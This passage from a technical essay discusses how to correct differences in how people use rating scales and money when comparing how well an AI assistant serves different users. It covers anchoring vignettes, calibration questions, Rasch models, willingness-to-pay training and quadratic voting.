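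For example, if Ben reads English as a second language, both sample answers may actually help him less. The correction would treat his disadvantage as strictness and remove it from the scores used to find whoever is worst served.

### Anchoring vignettes

One way around this is to ask people about somebody else's situation. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduces this method, called anchoring vignettes, for surveys that compare countries. The paper cites Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity in India but also by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. The lowest rates are in states such as Bihar, where lives are short and medical facilities are terrible.

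In their main example, people rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, using five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then answer the same question about five invented people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and is about to win. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. The other three have more influence than Moses but less than Alison.

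The simplest correction replaces a person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. Someone who rates themselves below Moses gets a 1, someone level with Moses gets a 2, and so on up to 11 for someone above Alison. This position doesn't depend on where the person draws the line between "little say" and "some say". People who give two vignettes the same rating, or put them in an unexpected order, can only be placed within a range of positions.

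In 2002 the researchers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair. But 40% of the Chinese respondents also rated their own influence below that of the vignette character Moses, and correcting for scale use put the Mexican respondents ahead.

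King and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the boundaries between answers depend on country, age, sex and education. Its unit is the standard deviation of the noise in people's perceptions. Chinese respondents came out 0.67 units above Mexican respondents in a standard analysis without vignettes, but 0.36 units below them in the model with vignettes. The boundary between "no say at all" and "little say" was about one unit lower in China, so Chinese respondents often answered "little say" where Mexicans would have answered "no say at all". Because the model estimates boundaries for types of people, only a sample of respondents has to rate the vignettes.

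There is no independent measure of political influence to check this against, but there is one for eyesight. When people in China and Slovakia rated how well they could recognise someone across a road, a standard analysis found no significant difference between the countries. An analysis using the vignettes found worse vision in China, and so did an eye chart. On the chart's scale, where 6 is normal and higher numbers are worse, the Chinese average was 10.8 and the Slovak average was 8.0.

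### What vignettes assume

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people judge the invented person by the same standards they apply to themselves. It fails if Ben is stoical about his own problems but sympathetic to a stranger's. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level in a description, apart from random error. This assumption failed when King and colleagues tested a question about a person who can run 20 kilometres. Some participants in sub-Saharan Africa saw willingness to run that far as a sign of oddity or even mental illness, so they judged the runner less healthy than someone who could run only five.

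Later tests have been discouraging. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) tested whether the perceived difference between two vignettes varies systematically with the reader, which it can't if everyone sees the same levels. To test response consistency, they inferred the standards people apply to themselves, using objective measures of their abilities. Ratings of physical and cognitive functioning by older people in England failed both tests, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

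*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* examined ratings of mobility and cognition by people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in India and most of the African countries, but not in Tanzania or most of the Asian countries. The correction is therefore least trustworthy in comparisons between countries, where people's standards are likely to differ most.

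Better writing can solve only part of the problem. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that detailed descriptions help readers picture the same situation but also make the invented person less like the reader. Readers may then find it harder to empathise and may apply different standards to that person than to themselves.

### Calibration questions about circles and lines

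Another approach uses calibration items unrelated to anybody's life. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, had 3,358 online workers in the United States rate 33 aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 to 100. The workers also answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were vignettes and nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curvy a line is.

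The common scale is that of the average respondent, so each calibration question's value is its average rating. For each person, the researchers plot the 18 ratings against the 18 averages and fit a straight line. The line's slope is the person's stretch. The researchers measure the shift at about 60 on the slider, because the line's height at zero depends heavily on its slope. Straight lines fit well, and the correlations between different demographic groups' average ratings were between 0.95 and 1.

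The shifts varied between people with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95 per cent of the stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. A difference that the average person marks as 20 points could thus be 8 points for one person and 32 for another. Age, income, religion and the other characteristics in the survey explained only 7 per cent of the variation in shifts and 14 per cent of the variation in stretches. Most of the variation is therefore within groups, and much of it averages out when a developer compares large groups.

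Correcting individuals is much harder. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error of a person's stretch was 0.27, nearly as large as the true standard deviation of 0.29. Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce extreme values, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other statistics for the whole sample instead of correcting each person's answers. A max-min rule applied to individually corrected ratings would be especially vulnerable, since the person with the lowest corrected value may be the one whose value was lowered most by error.

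The adjustment barely changed which characteristics were associated with life satisfaction, but it changed some results about anxiety. Each step up a six-point scale of religious attendance was associated with 1.8 more points of freedom from anxiety before the adjustment and 0.9 after it. People from different groups used the slider similarly at around 67, the average for life satisfaction, but less so at around 54, the average for freedom from anxiety. At around 54, someone who attended services more than once a week would mark the same level about 4.5 points higher than an otherwise similar person who never attended. A developer who calibrates only with good answers could therefore miss differences in how people rate mediocre ones, which matter more for finding the worst-served group.

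Adjustment cut the variance of life satisfaction by more than half, though only about a fifth of the reductions in variance came from correcting for scale use and the rest from removing random response errors. To check the adjustment against an objective measure, the researchers asked people to rate their height on the slider and, separately, to give it in feet and inches. The standardised relationship between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after adjustment. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

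Visual questions avoid the problems of vignettes but correct only part of the difference in scale use. On average across 60 kinds of calibration question, about three fifths of the variation was common to all kinds, and the rest was specific to the kind of question. Someone who rates grey circles much as other people do may therefore still rate advice harshly. Corrections also become less accurate over time. When many of the same people answered again, typically seven weeks later, 89 per cent of the variation in stretches had persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variation in shifts had.

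### Matching tastes to sounds

The methods so far mostly guard against differences that exist only in the ratings, but research on taste shows that ordinary labels can also hide real differences. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk studied supertasters, who find certain chemicals intensely bitter when others barely notice them. On a scale from "no taste" to "very strong taste", supertasters and other people can give similar answers even though their sensations differ greatly, because each person judges "very strong" by the tastes they know. Bartoshuk compared such labels to marks on an elastic ruler, which stretches to fit each person's experience.

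Magnitude matching avoids this problem by having people rate tastes and an unrelated sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, on the same scale. Suppose a supertaster finds black coffee twice as strong as a certain tone, and someone else finds it half as strong. If the tone is equally loud to both, the coffee tastes four times as strong to the supertaster. In Bartoshuk's experiments, supertasters matched tastes to louder sounds than other people did.

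Her general labelled magnitude scale applies the same idea to a single question. It is a line whose top label is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so people have to rate a taste against all their other sensations, including pain and bright light. The labels in between are spaced unevenly to reflect how people use the words, with "strong" about a third of the way up. The scale works if the strongest sensation people can imagine is unrelated to how sensitive they are to taste. It is less suitable for comparing pain, since someone who has been through childbirth or a severe burn may imagine a much worse extreme than someone who hasn't.

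A single tone is enough to set the unit because everyone shares a natural zero, the absence of sensation. Ratings of benefit have no such zero, so they need at least two calibration items. The choice of items also matters. If taste researchers had calibrated with a bitter drink and assumed it was equally bitter for everyone, their correction would have erased the difference between supertasters and other people. Likewise, a developer who suspects that medical answers serve one group worse shouldn't use medical answers to calibrate that group's ratings.

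### Severity models in language-model evaluation

Several studies from 2026 apply models of strict and lenient raters to language models. The models come from educational testing, where examiners who grade the same essays may differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use one called the many-facet Rasch model, which gives the odds that a rater chooses category $k$ over the category below it:

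$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of output $n$, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $i$, $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_{jk}$ lets the boundaries between categories differ by rater. If one rater has a 75 per cent chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories, a rater who is one unit more severe has a 52 per cent chance.

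Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. T5 had the highest average raw rating of the language models. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook it and also scored higher than summaries written by people. Severe raters who kept to the middle of the scale had scored one of these two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. They had to fit the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version. This brings back the anchoring problem, because the new ranking also depends on how the separate fits line up with one another.

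*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same kind of model for hate-speech ratings. It treats poor fit as evidence of a problem with the raters, the questions or the concept, not as a reason to add parameters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to language models, estimating severity separately for human and model judges of summaries, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses it to audit the severity of models that score essays.

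None of these studies tests whether corrected ratings show who is better off. They are meant to measure the quality of a text, so the Rasch model gives each output one quality $\theta_n$ for all raters. That is reasonable when raters judge whether a summary covers the article. But if they judge how well an answer served them, and answers really do serve Ben worse, the model will attribute his lower ratings to severity and remove the difference.

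*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* partly separates taste from scale use. It groups people who label texts as racist or not into clusters with similar perspectives, then estimates each person's threshold within their cluster. The model therefore represents differences in strictness within a cluster separately from disagreements between clusters about what racism is. However, each cluster has its own scale, so comparing levels between clusters would still require an anchor.

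### Choosing calibration items for an assistant

A developer collecting feedback on an assistant could use several kinds of calibration item, each of which needs a different assumption.

| Calibration item | What has to be the same for everyone | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A visual question, such as how dark a circle is | What people see, and the way they use the slider for circles and for answers | Some people are strict only about answers |
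| A described user and what happened to them | The level people see in the description, and their standards for that user and themselves | People fill in missing details from their own lives |
| A real answer to a routine request, such as converting miles to kilometres | How much the answer helps | It helps people who can't check it more, or misleads them more |
| No answer | How much people lose | People with nobody else to ask lose more |

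Described users seem the best main choice, because the developer can state the outcome as well as the answer. One description might say that Rosa asked how to reset a password, followed the steps and got back into her account two minutes later. In another, the steps refer to a menu that doesn't exist, and Rosa gives up after half an hour. Raters then say how well the assistant served Rosa, using the same slider and labels they use for answers to their own questions. King and colleagues change the names to suit each respondent's culture and sex, put the vignettes in random order, and recommend asking people about themselves before showing them the vignettes.

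Visual questions are a useful check. In the well-being survey, people's average ratings of the vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, but their average ratings on the visual questions correlated at only 0.12 with those life ratings. The vignettes may capture habits specific to judging lives, or people may have projected their own situations onto them. If described users and visual questions suggest similar corrections for a group, the developer can be more confident in the correction. If only the described users suggest a large correction, it would be prudent to run the max-min rule with and without that correction.

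The items should cover the range in which people's real ratings fall, with extra ones near the bottom. King and colleagues found that two or three well-placed vignettes provide much of the benefit. Two items are enough to estimate a shift and a stretch, but not to detect a bad item, so I would use at least six. Precision then depends mainly on the number of raters. Judging by the well-being survey, six questions would leave a standard error of about 7 points in one person's shift and 0.47 in their stretch. Averaging over 100 people reduces these to about 0.7 points and 0.05, which is enough to detect a difference of about three points in the average shift between two groups of 100.

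Each rater can score only some of the outputs, as long as the sets they score overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters for each output and warn that a group of raters will be poorly linked to the rest if nobody outside the group scores the same outputs. If German speakers rate only German answers and English speakers only English ones, no statistical model can tell whether low scores come from strict raters or poor answers.

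### Testing invariance between groups and languages

A set of survey questions has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. The usual test fits two models, one where each group has its own stretches and shifts for the questions and one where these are equal across groups, then checks whether the second fits much worse. Equal stretches, or metric invariance, allow gaps within one group to be compared with gaps within another. Comparing average levels also requires equal shifts, or scalar invariance, and max-min needs this stronger condition. According to *A Meeting Report*, on a conference the OECD hosted in 2018, formal tests very often reject invariance between countries.

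With calibration items, the developer can allow for a general shift and stretch in each group's ratings and look for items that don't fit the pattern. Suppose English speakers give four items average ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and German speakers give them 30, 40, 50 and 75. For the first three items, the German average is 20 plus half the English average. The same formula predicts a German average of 60 for the fourth item, but the actual average is 75. Perhaps the translation made the answer sound better, or the answer describes a service that is more useful in Germany. With only three items, the developer could see that something was wrong but not which item was responsible. Two items couldn't reveal a problem at all, because a straight line fits any two points.

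Like the correction, this test can't detect when every item is worth less to German speakers by the same amount, because all the points stay on a line and the items pass. For evidence from outside the ratings, the developer might ask people to rate on the same slider how long a task took them, then compare the ratings with the recorded times. If the correction doesn't bring the two groups' ratings of the same time closer together, it is probably not capturing how they use the slider. A good result would not prove that the described users mean the same to both groups.

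Response consistency needs its own test. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues had people describe and rate their own health, then showed them vignettes in a later interview that were really descriptions of themselves. A developer could do the same with people's accounts of how an assistant helped them. If Ben rates his own experience 70 but rates the same events 50 when they seem to be a stranger's, the developer shouldn't use his ratings of strangers to correct his ratings of himself.

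To compare languages, the developer can randomly assign bilingual people to rate the same described users in English or in German. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average ratings larger than sampling error must come from the wording of the labels or descriptions. The developer can then adjust for the wording before comparing people who speak only one of the languages. Those people may still have different standards, which bilingual raters may not share because they often know both cultures.

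## Ask what an improvement is worth in money, time or points

Correcting slider positions requires calibration items because the positions mean nothing outside the survey. Money buys things outside the survey, so if Ana would give up $5 to get one answer instead of another, she would go without whatever else the $5 could have bought. The same is true of Ben. A dollar therefore looks like a unit that everyone already shares.

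*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) defines willingness to pay as the highest price a person would pay for something. At that price, buying it and keeping the money are equally good to that person. For an assistant, the purchase can be an improvement, such as getting response A instead of a worse response B. Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which someone who already has the better response would settle for the worse one.

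### Why an honest bid is the best bid

If a seller charged Ana whatever she offered, she would offer less than the answer was worth to her. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure (1964) removes this incentive by setting the price independently of her bid. Ana states the most she would pay, and then the experimenter draws a price at random. If her bid is at least that price, she buys the answer at that price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

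Suppose the answer is worth $v$ to Ana, she bids $b$, and the price $p$ is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $15. Her expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{15}\int_0^b (v-p)\,dp=\frac{1}{15}\Big(vb-\frac{b^2}{2}\Big),$$

which is highest when $b=v$. If the answer is worth $6, an honest bid earns her $1.20 on average. A bid of $8 would sometimes make her buy at $7, and a bid of $4 would sometimes make her miss a bargain at $5. Either mistake cuts her expected gain to $1.07, so misstating her value by a third costs her only 13 cents. The procedure rewards honesty, but the reward for thinking hard about the exact figure is small.

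People also have to understand the rules. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites a paper on the procedure's failure with inexperienced participants. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, 530 people talked to four language models and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each. Before bidding, they answered questions about two invented bidders, including how much each would pay. Each correct answer about the payment was associated with bids 50 cents lower, when the average bid was $2.96. Someone who misunderstands the procedure can therefore appear to have more at stake than they do.

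Nobody in that experiment received or paid for a subscription, as the researchers explained afterwards. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, likewise gave 117 people a $15 allowance to bid for access to their favourite of four models, but did not carry out the transactions. Such bids show what people say they would pay.

### Training a model on stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, used stated amounts to train a language model. They begin by proving that records of which response won cannot always identify the best model. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first gives a better answer about medication, and the second writes a better birthday message. One developer might care more about the medication and another about the message, although both agree on which answer is better for each prompt. Their comparisons would be identical,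 so any training method that uses only comparisons, however many there are, must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

The Bradley–Terry model is used to estimate the size of a preference from how often each response wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win almost every time, though removing the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they can't show how often one response beats the other.

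Their alternative is to ask how much the better response is worth. If $w_n$ is the stated amount for moving from $y_n$ to $y'_n$ on prompt $x_n$, they choose the reward function that minimises

$$\sum_n \big(r(x_n,y'_n)-r(x_n,y_n)-w_n\big)^2.$$

They also apply this squared error directly to the policy, as DPO does with comparisons, and call the result CDPO.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they ranked the two responses and entered the most they would happily spend to get the better one. Ranking and stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than ranking alone. The dataset also includes pairs for which the labellers gave amounts relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed with one another about 67 per cent of the time.

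The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. Over 401 cases, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.27 per cent of the time and DPO 83.29 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67 per cent of the time and DPO 33.33 per cent. These last two figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. The results are good evidence that stated amounts provide information about which prompts matter, which comparisons lack according to the theorem.

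The evidence from full training runs is weaker. With simulated preferences from a known reward model, CDPO reached a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO, but those labels had none of the noise found in amounts stated by people. With the human data, CDPO and DPO gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of the time. CDPO's lead was larger, 56.7 to 52.8 per cent, when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its stated amount. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the training settings. The unweighted figures became 65.0 and 50.0 per cent with a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy, and both fell to 34.0 with a stronger one. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9 per cent of the time and DPO 3.8 per cent. CDPO therefore won about 55 per cent more often, but both rates are very low and Whitfill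 and Slocum report no margin of error.

### Why the amounts do not yet compare people

Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy the developer's own preference, and state that they are "not facing a social choice problem of aggregating preferences across people". Their labellers stand in for the developer, one of the roles Coyne distinguished, and received bonuses for agreeing with one another. Paying for agreement is sensible when labellers are supposed to apply one standard, but it would be a bad way to collect Ana's and Ben's preferences because it would reward them for hiding their disagreement.

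Whitfill and Slocum also remove the common unit from the training data. They call money a natural way to calibrate labellers, but then divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. If Ana would pay $2, $4 and $6 for three improvements and Ben would pay 20, 40 and 60 cents, their lists become identical. The division removes the difference whether Ana has ten times as much at stake or ten times as much money. This is the equal-spread scaling from an earlier section, applied to dollars. Since no two labellers judged the same training pair, the scaling can also remove real differences between the pairs they received. The theorem that Whitfill and Slocum cite in support shows that rescaling one preference is harmless, but it does not cover rescaling several people's preferences by different amounts.

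The amounts also don't set a zero point, because, like comparisons, they measure only differences between responses and leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A developer could ask how much each response is worth compared with no answer, but this has the same weakness as using a refusal as the baseline.

### A dollar is worth more to some people

Let $\lambda_i$ be the value of an extra dollar to party $i$, measured on the common scale. For small improvements, the party's willingness to pay is

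$$w_i=\frac{r_i(x,y')-r_i(x,y)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however many dollars a person already has. This makes $\lambda_i$ constant for that person. Using dollars to compare Ana with Ben requires the stronger assumption that $\lambda_i$ is the same for both. If Ben is poor, an extra dollar probably matters more to him than to Ana, so he will offer fewer dollars than she does for an improvement that does them equal good.

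Suppose Ana has four times Ben's income and would pay $4 for each unit of reward, while Ben would pay $1. Ben's lower income then compresses his scale to a quarter of its proper length relative to Ana's. Under max-min, a compressed scale helps him if the developer counts gains and hurts him if the developer counts losses.

A common remedy in economics is to multiply each person's dollars by a distributional weight,

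$$\omega_i=\left(\frac{\bar m}{m_i}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $m_i$ is the person's income, $\bar m$ is the average income, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. With $\eta=0$ a dollar counts equally for everyone. With $\eta=1$, which corresponds to measuring the benefit of money by the logarithm of income, Ben's dollars count four times as much as Ana's. With $\eta=2$ they count sixteen times as much. The table keeps Ana's dollars as they are and multiplies Ben's. The gains are what each would pay for a response over no answer, and the losses are what each would pay to have their favourite response instead.

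| Measured from | $\eta$ | A (Ana, Ben) | B (Ana, Ben) | C (Ana, Ben) | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 12, 1 | 8, 2 | 4, 3.5 | C |
| No answer | 1 | 12, 4 | 8, 8 | 4, 14 | B |
| No answer | 2 | 12, 16 | 8, 32 | 4, 56 | A |
| Each person's favourite | 0 | 0, −2.5 | −4, −1.5 | −8, 0 | A |
| Each person's favourite | 1 | 0, −10 | −4, −6 | −8, 0 | B |
| Each person's favourite | 2 | 0, −40 | −4, −24 | −8, 0 | C |

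Without weights, Ben gets his favourite response in the first row and his least favourite in the fourth because he is poor. Weights that are too strong reverse both results. But a rough weight is much better than none. If $\eta=1$ is correct, the developer still gets B from gains with any $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and from losses with any $\eta$ between about 0.34 and 1.21.

The sum rule, by contrast, picks A from either starting point when dollars are unweighted, because Ana can outbid Ben. The same thing happens, less visibly, if a developer fits one reward function to both people's unscaled amounts by minimizing squared error, which averages them. Ana would pay $8 to have A instead of C, and Ben would pay $2.50 for the reverse, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by $2.75, even though C is ahead on the true scale.

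No survey of spending can establish the right value of $\eta$ for comparing people, for the reason Robbins gave. Income also doesn't fully determine how much a dollar is worth to someone. Two people on the same salary may have different debts, and a person whose employer pays for the assistant may bid as though the money were free.

### Paying, accepting and only saying

A developer who chooses money must also choose whether to ask what people would pay for an improvement or what they would accept to give it up. People usually ask for far more than they would pay. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that the ratio of the second amount to the first averaged about 3.3 across many kinds of goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, and the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain it. *Valuing healthcare goods and services* (2020)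 reports lower ratios for healthcare, from 0.60 to 4.01, and finds that they vary with income. In theory, the two amounts should be almost equal for small improvements. If money has logarithmic value, someone with $1,000 a week who would pay $10 for a better assistant should accept about $10.10 to give it up.

If everyone's ratio were 3.3, switching questions would stretch all the scales equally and would not change the max-min choice. But people who would pay a lot would not reliably demand a lot. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, compared the two amounts for a lottery ticket in a survey of 3,000 American adults, with real money at stake. The correlation was slightly negative, compared with around 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students. A later study of 4,000 adults, *Willingness to Accept, Willingness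 to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), again found at best a weak correlation. The correlation could be higher for an assistant, because attitudes to risk affect how people value a lottery ticket but may not affect how they value a better answer. If it isn't higher, who appears to have the most at stake will depend largely on which question is asked.

Asking what Ana would accept to lose a response treats it as already hers, while asking what she would pay for it treats it as something she has to earn. Willingness to accept fits better when a change would make the current model worse for some users, and it isn't limited by what they can afford. But it has no upper limit, so one enormous demand could decide the outcome under a rule that counts losses.

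Another problem with stated amounts is that people often say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of stated amounts by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues gathered 83 pairs of hypothetical and actual values from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 and the highest was about 25. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods and services, and found an average overstatement of 21 per cent across 77 studies.

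Both meta-analyses found more overstatement for more valuable things. Murphy and colleagues report that the predicted ratio is about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50. They warn that these results depend on how one specifies the model, and their simplest model predicts a ratio of 1.84 at about $7. The two analyses' findings also conflict on how to ask. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options with prices attached, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring amounts from such choices added about 10 percentage points of bias compared with asking directly.

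An overstatement that is the same for everyone cancels when a developer compares people. An extra 21 per cent of overstatement on one side would not change the max-min choice on properly weighted gains either, because it is well within the factor-of-two margin found earlier. The choice could be wrong if some people overstate by a factor of three and others hardly at all, and averages across goods do not show how much individuals differ.

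### Stated amounts as attitudes

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, doubt that such answers measure willingness to pay. In their view, someone who says they would give $20 to protect a falcon is expressing how strongly they feel about falcons, and does so in dollars because they were asked for a dollar amount.

They compare this with laboratory studies of loudness, in which people hear a series of tones and give each a number in proportion to how loud it sounds. If everyone has to call the first tone 10, their numbers are similar. Without a set standard, people still roughly agree that one tone is twice as loud as another, but some use numbers around 5 and others around 500. Researchers don't conclude that the second group hears louder sounds. A question about dollars is like the loudness task without a standard, because it has a meaningful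 zero, no upper limit and no standard item with a fixed price.

In one study, visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues. Average dollar amounts and average importance ratings put the issues in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But differences between the issues explained only 4 per cent of the variance in dollar answers, against 8 to 16 per cent for three rating scales. When the researchers replaced each person's answers with ranks, these figures rose to 23 per cent for dollars and 26 to 28 per cent for the ratings, so much of the noise in the dollar answers came from how each person used the dollar scale. Kahneman and colleagues add that stated amounts usually have little or no correlation with income, which is hard to explain if the amounts reflect what people can afford.

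The amounts also change with the context. When people priced public health and environmental problems separately, only 41 per cent of those who gave different amounts gave more to the health problem. When others had to choose which of the two to fund, 66 per cent chose health. People's answers also shift towards numbers mentioned in the question, even arbitrary ones.

This evidence comes from hypothetical questions about public issues, and people may know better what a good answer to their own question is worth. Still, the bids in *PRISM-X* show a similar pattern. Bids and ratings agreed on the best model 72.3 per cent of the time. But after allowing for the model, the topic and technical errors, stable differences between people accounted for 62 per cent of the remaining variance in bids, compared with 23 per cent in ratings. The differences in bids had a standard deviation of about $1.93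 a week, while people bid only 43 cents more for the most popular model than for the basic one. Some of these differences must reflect income and real need, but the bids can't show how much without a standard item. Karim found no significant relationship between how highly people rated a model's prose and originality and how much they bid, though a study of 117 people could easily miss a modest one.

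In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about ordinary annotation, arguing that annotators often make up a preference on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Asking people to price the same improvement twice, some weeks apart, would be an easy way to check whether their amounts are stable.

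If the attitude view is right, each person's dollars have a zero but an arbitrary unit, and the Nash product rule can handle that case. The products of the unweighted gains in the table are 12 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, so the rule picks B without income weights. At least for small improvements, neither a habit of naming large numbers nor a large income affects its choice. The main obstacle is that one zero makes the whole product zero, and 18.2 per cent of bids in *PRISM-X* were zero. The rule is therefore better suited to a group's average gain than to single bids. Alternatively, the developer could give everyone a standard improvement with a fixed value, as Whitfill and Slocum did for part of their data, and accept the usual assumption that it matters equally to everyone.

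### Waiting time, points and votes

A developer could avoid the effect of income differences by asking people to give up something they all have in more equal amounts. The simplest way is to give everyone the same allowance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants used identical fixed endowments to bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. Everyone could therefore afford to bid, but if participants keep what they don't spend, a dollar saved is still worth more to a poorer participant.

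Another option is to ask how many extra minutes a person would wait for the better answer. Everyone has the same number of hours in a day, but a minute matters more to a nurse on a busy shift than to someone with a free afternoon. The nurse would wait less for an equally useful answer, which would compress her scale just as poverty compressed Ben's. In an emergency, waiting also makes the answer less useful.

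Existing work with time doesn't measure what an improvement is worth. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) uses the time people take to choose between two responses to estimate how strongly they prefer one, since easy choices tend to be quick. Kaufmann describes such signals as often noisy and confounded, and tested this one with simulated response times. Time spent with an assistant is also a poor substitute for asking people. In *PRISM-X*, signals such as which model people wrote to first, or how much they wrote, matched their stated favourite only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four models.

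Each person gets 100 points to divide between possible improvements. Unlike money or time, points have no use outside the exercise, so unspent points are worthless. But if each point has the same effect, a person does best by putting all 100 on the improvement they care about most, so the division may not show how much the others matter to them.

Quadratic costs address this by making $v$ votes for an improvement cost $v^2$ points. Survey researchers already use the method for political questions. Let $s_k$ be a person's stake in improvement $k$, and suppose that each vote is equally likely to help whichever improvement it goes to. Maximising $\sum_k s_kv_k$ with a budget of $\sum_k v_k^2=100$ gives

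$$v_k=\frac{10\,s_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}}.$$

Each person's votes are now proportional to their stakes. If Ben's stakes in a better answer about dialysis and a better recipe are 8 and 6, he casts 8 and 6 votes, which use 64 and 36 points. But if Ana's stakes are 4 and 3, she also casts 8 and 6 votes. The square root in the formula gives everyone's stakes the same overall length, much as dividing by the standard deviation does. Letting people buy votes with their own money would preserve the difference between Ana and Ben, but votes would again depend on income.

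| What people give up | What has to be equal for everyone | Use with AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | The value of a dollar | Stated amounts in Whitfill and Slocum, and hypothetical bids in *PRISM-X* |
| Money from an equal allowance | The value of a dollar they could keep | Bids for the use of an AI tool |
| Waiting time | The cost of a minute | Apparently untried; Kaufmann studied decision times instead |
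| Points from an equal budget | The total stake in everything on the list | Whitfill and Slocum suggest a fixed budget as future work |
| Votes with quadratic costs | The overall length of the stakes on the list | Apparently untried |

With both kinds of point budget, a person's votes for one answer depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the developer adds an answer about organ transplants, in which Ben's stake is 24 and Ana's is zero. Ben now casts about 9.2 votes for that answer and only 3.1 for the one about dialysis, while Ana still casts 8 for the dialysis answer. Their stakes in the dialysis answer haven't changed, but Ben now appears to care less about it than Ana does, because he has something more important to spend his points on.

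## Guard against ratings given to sway the result

Every anchor described so far depends on people answering honestly. But if a rule gives priority to whoever is worst off, people can gain by seeming worse off than they are.

### The reward for looking badly served

Compared with getting no answer, A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Ana and 1, 2 and 3.5 to Ben, so max-min picks B. Ben can get C, his favourite, by reporting a quarter of each gain or by answering some comparisons at random. Both shrink his measured gains, which also switched the choice to C when his unit was wrong or his choices were noisy. If the developer measures losses from each person's favourite response instead, Ben can get C by quadrupling his reported losses. Ana can get A in the same way. If both report a quarter of their gains, max-min picks B again, but either can then get their favourite by shrinking their reported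 gains further.

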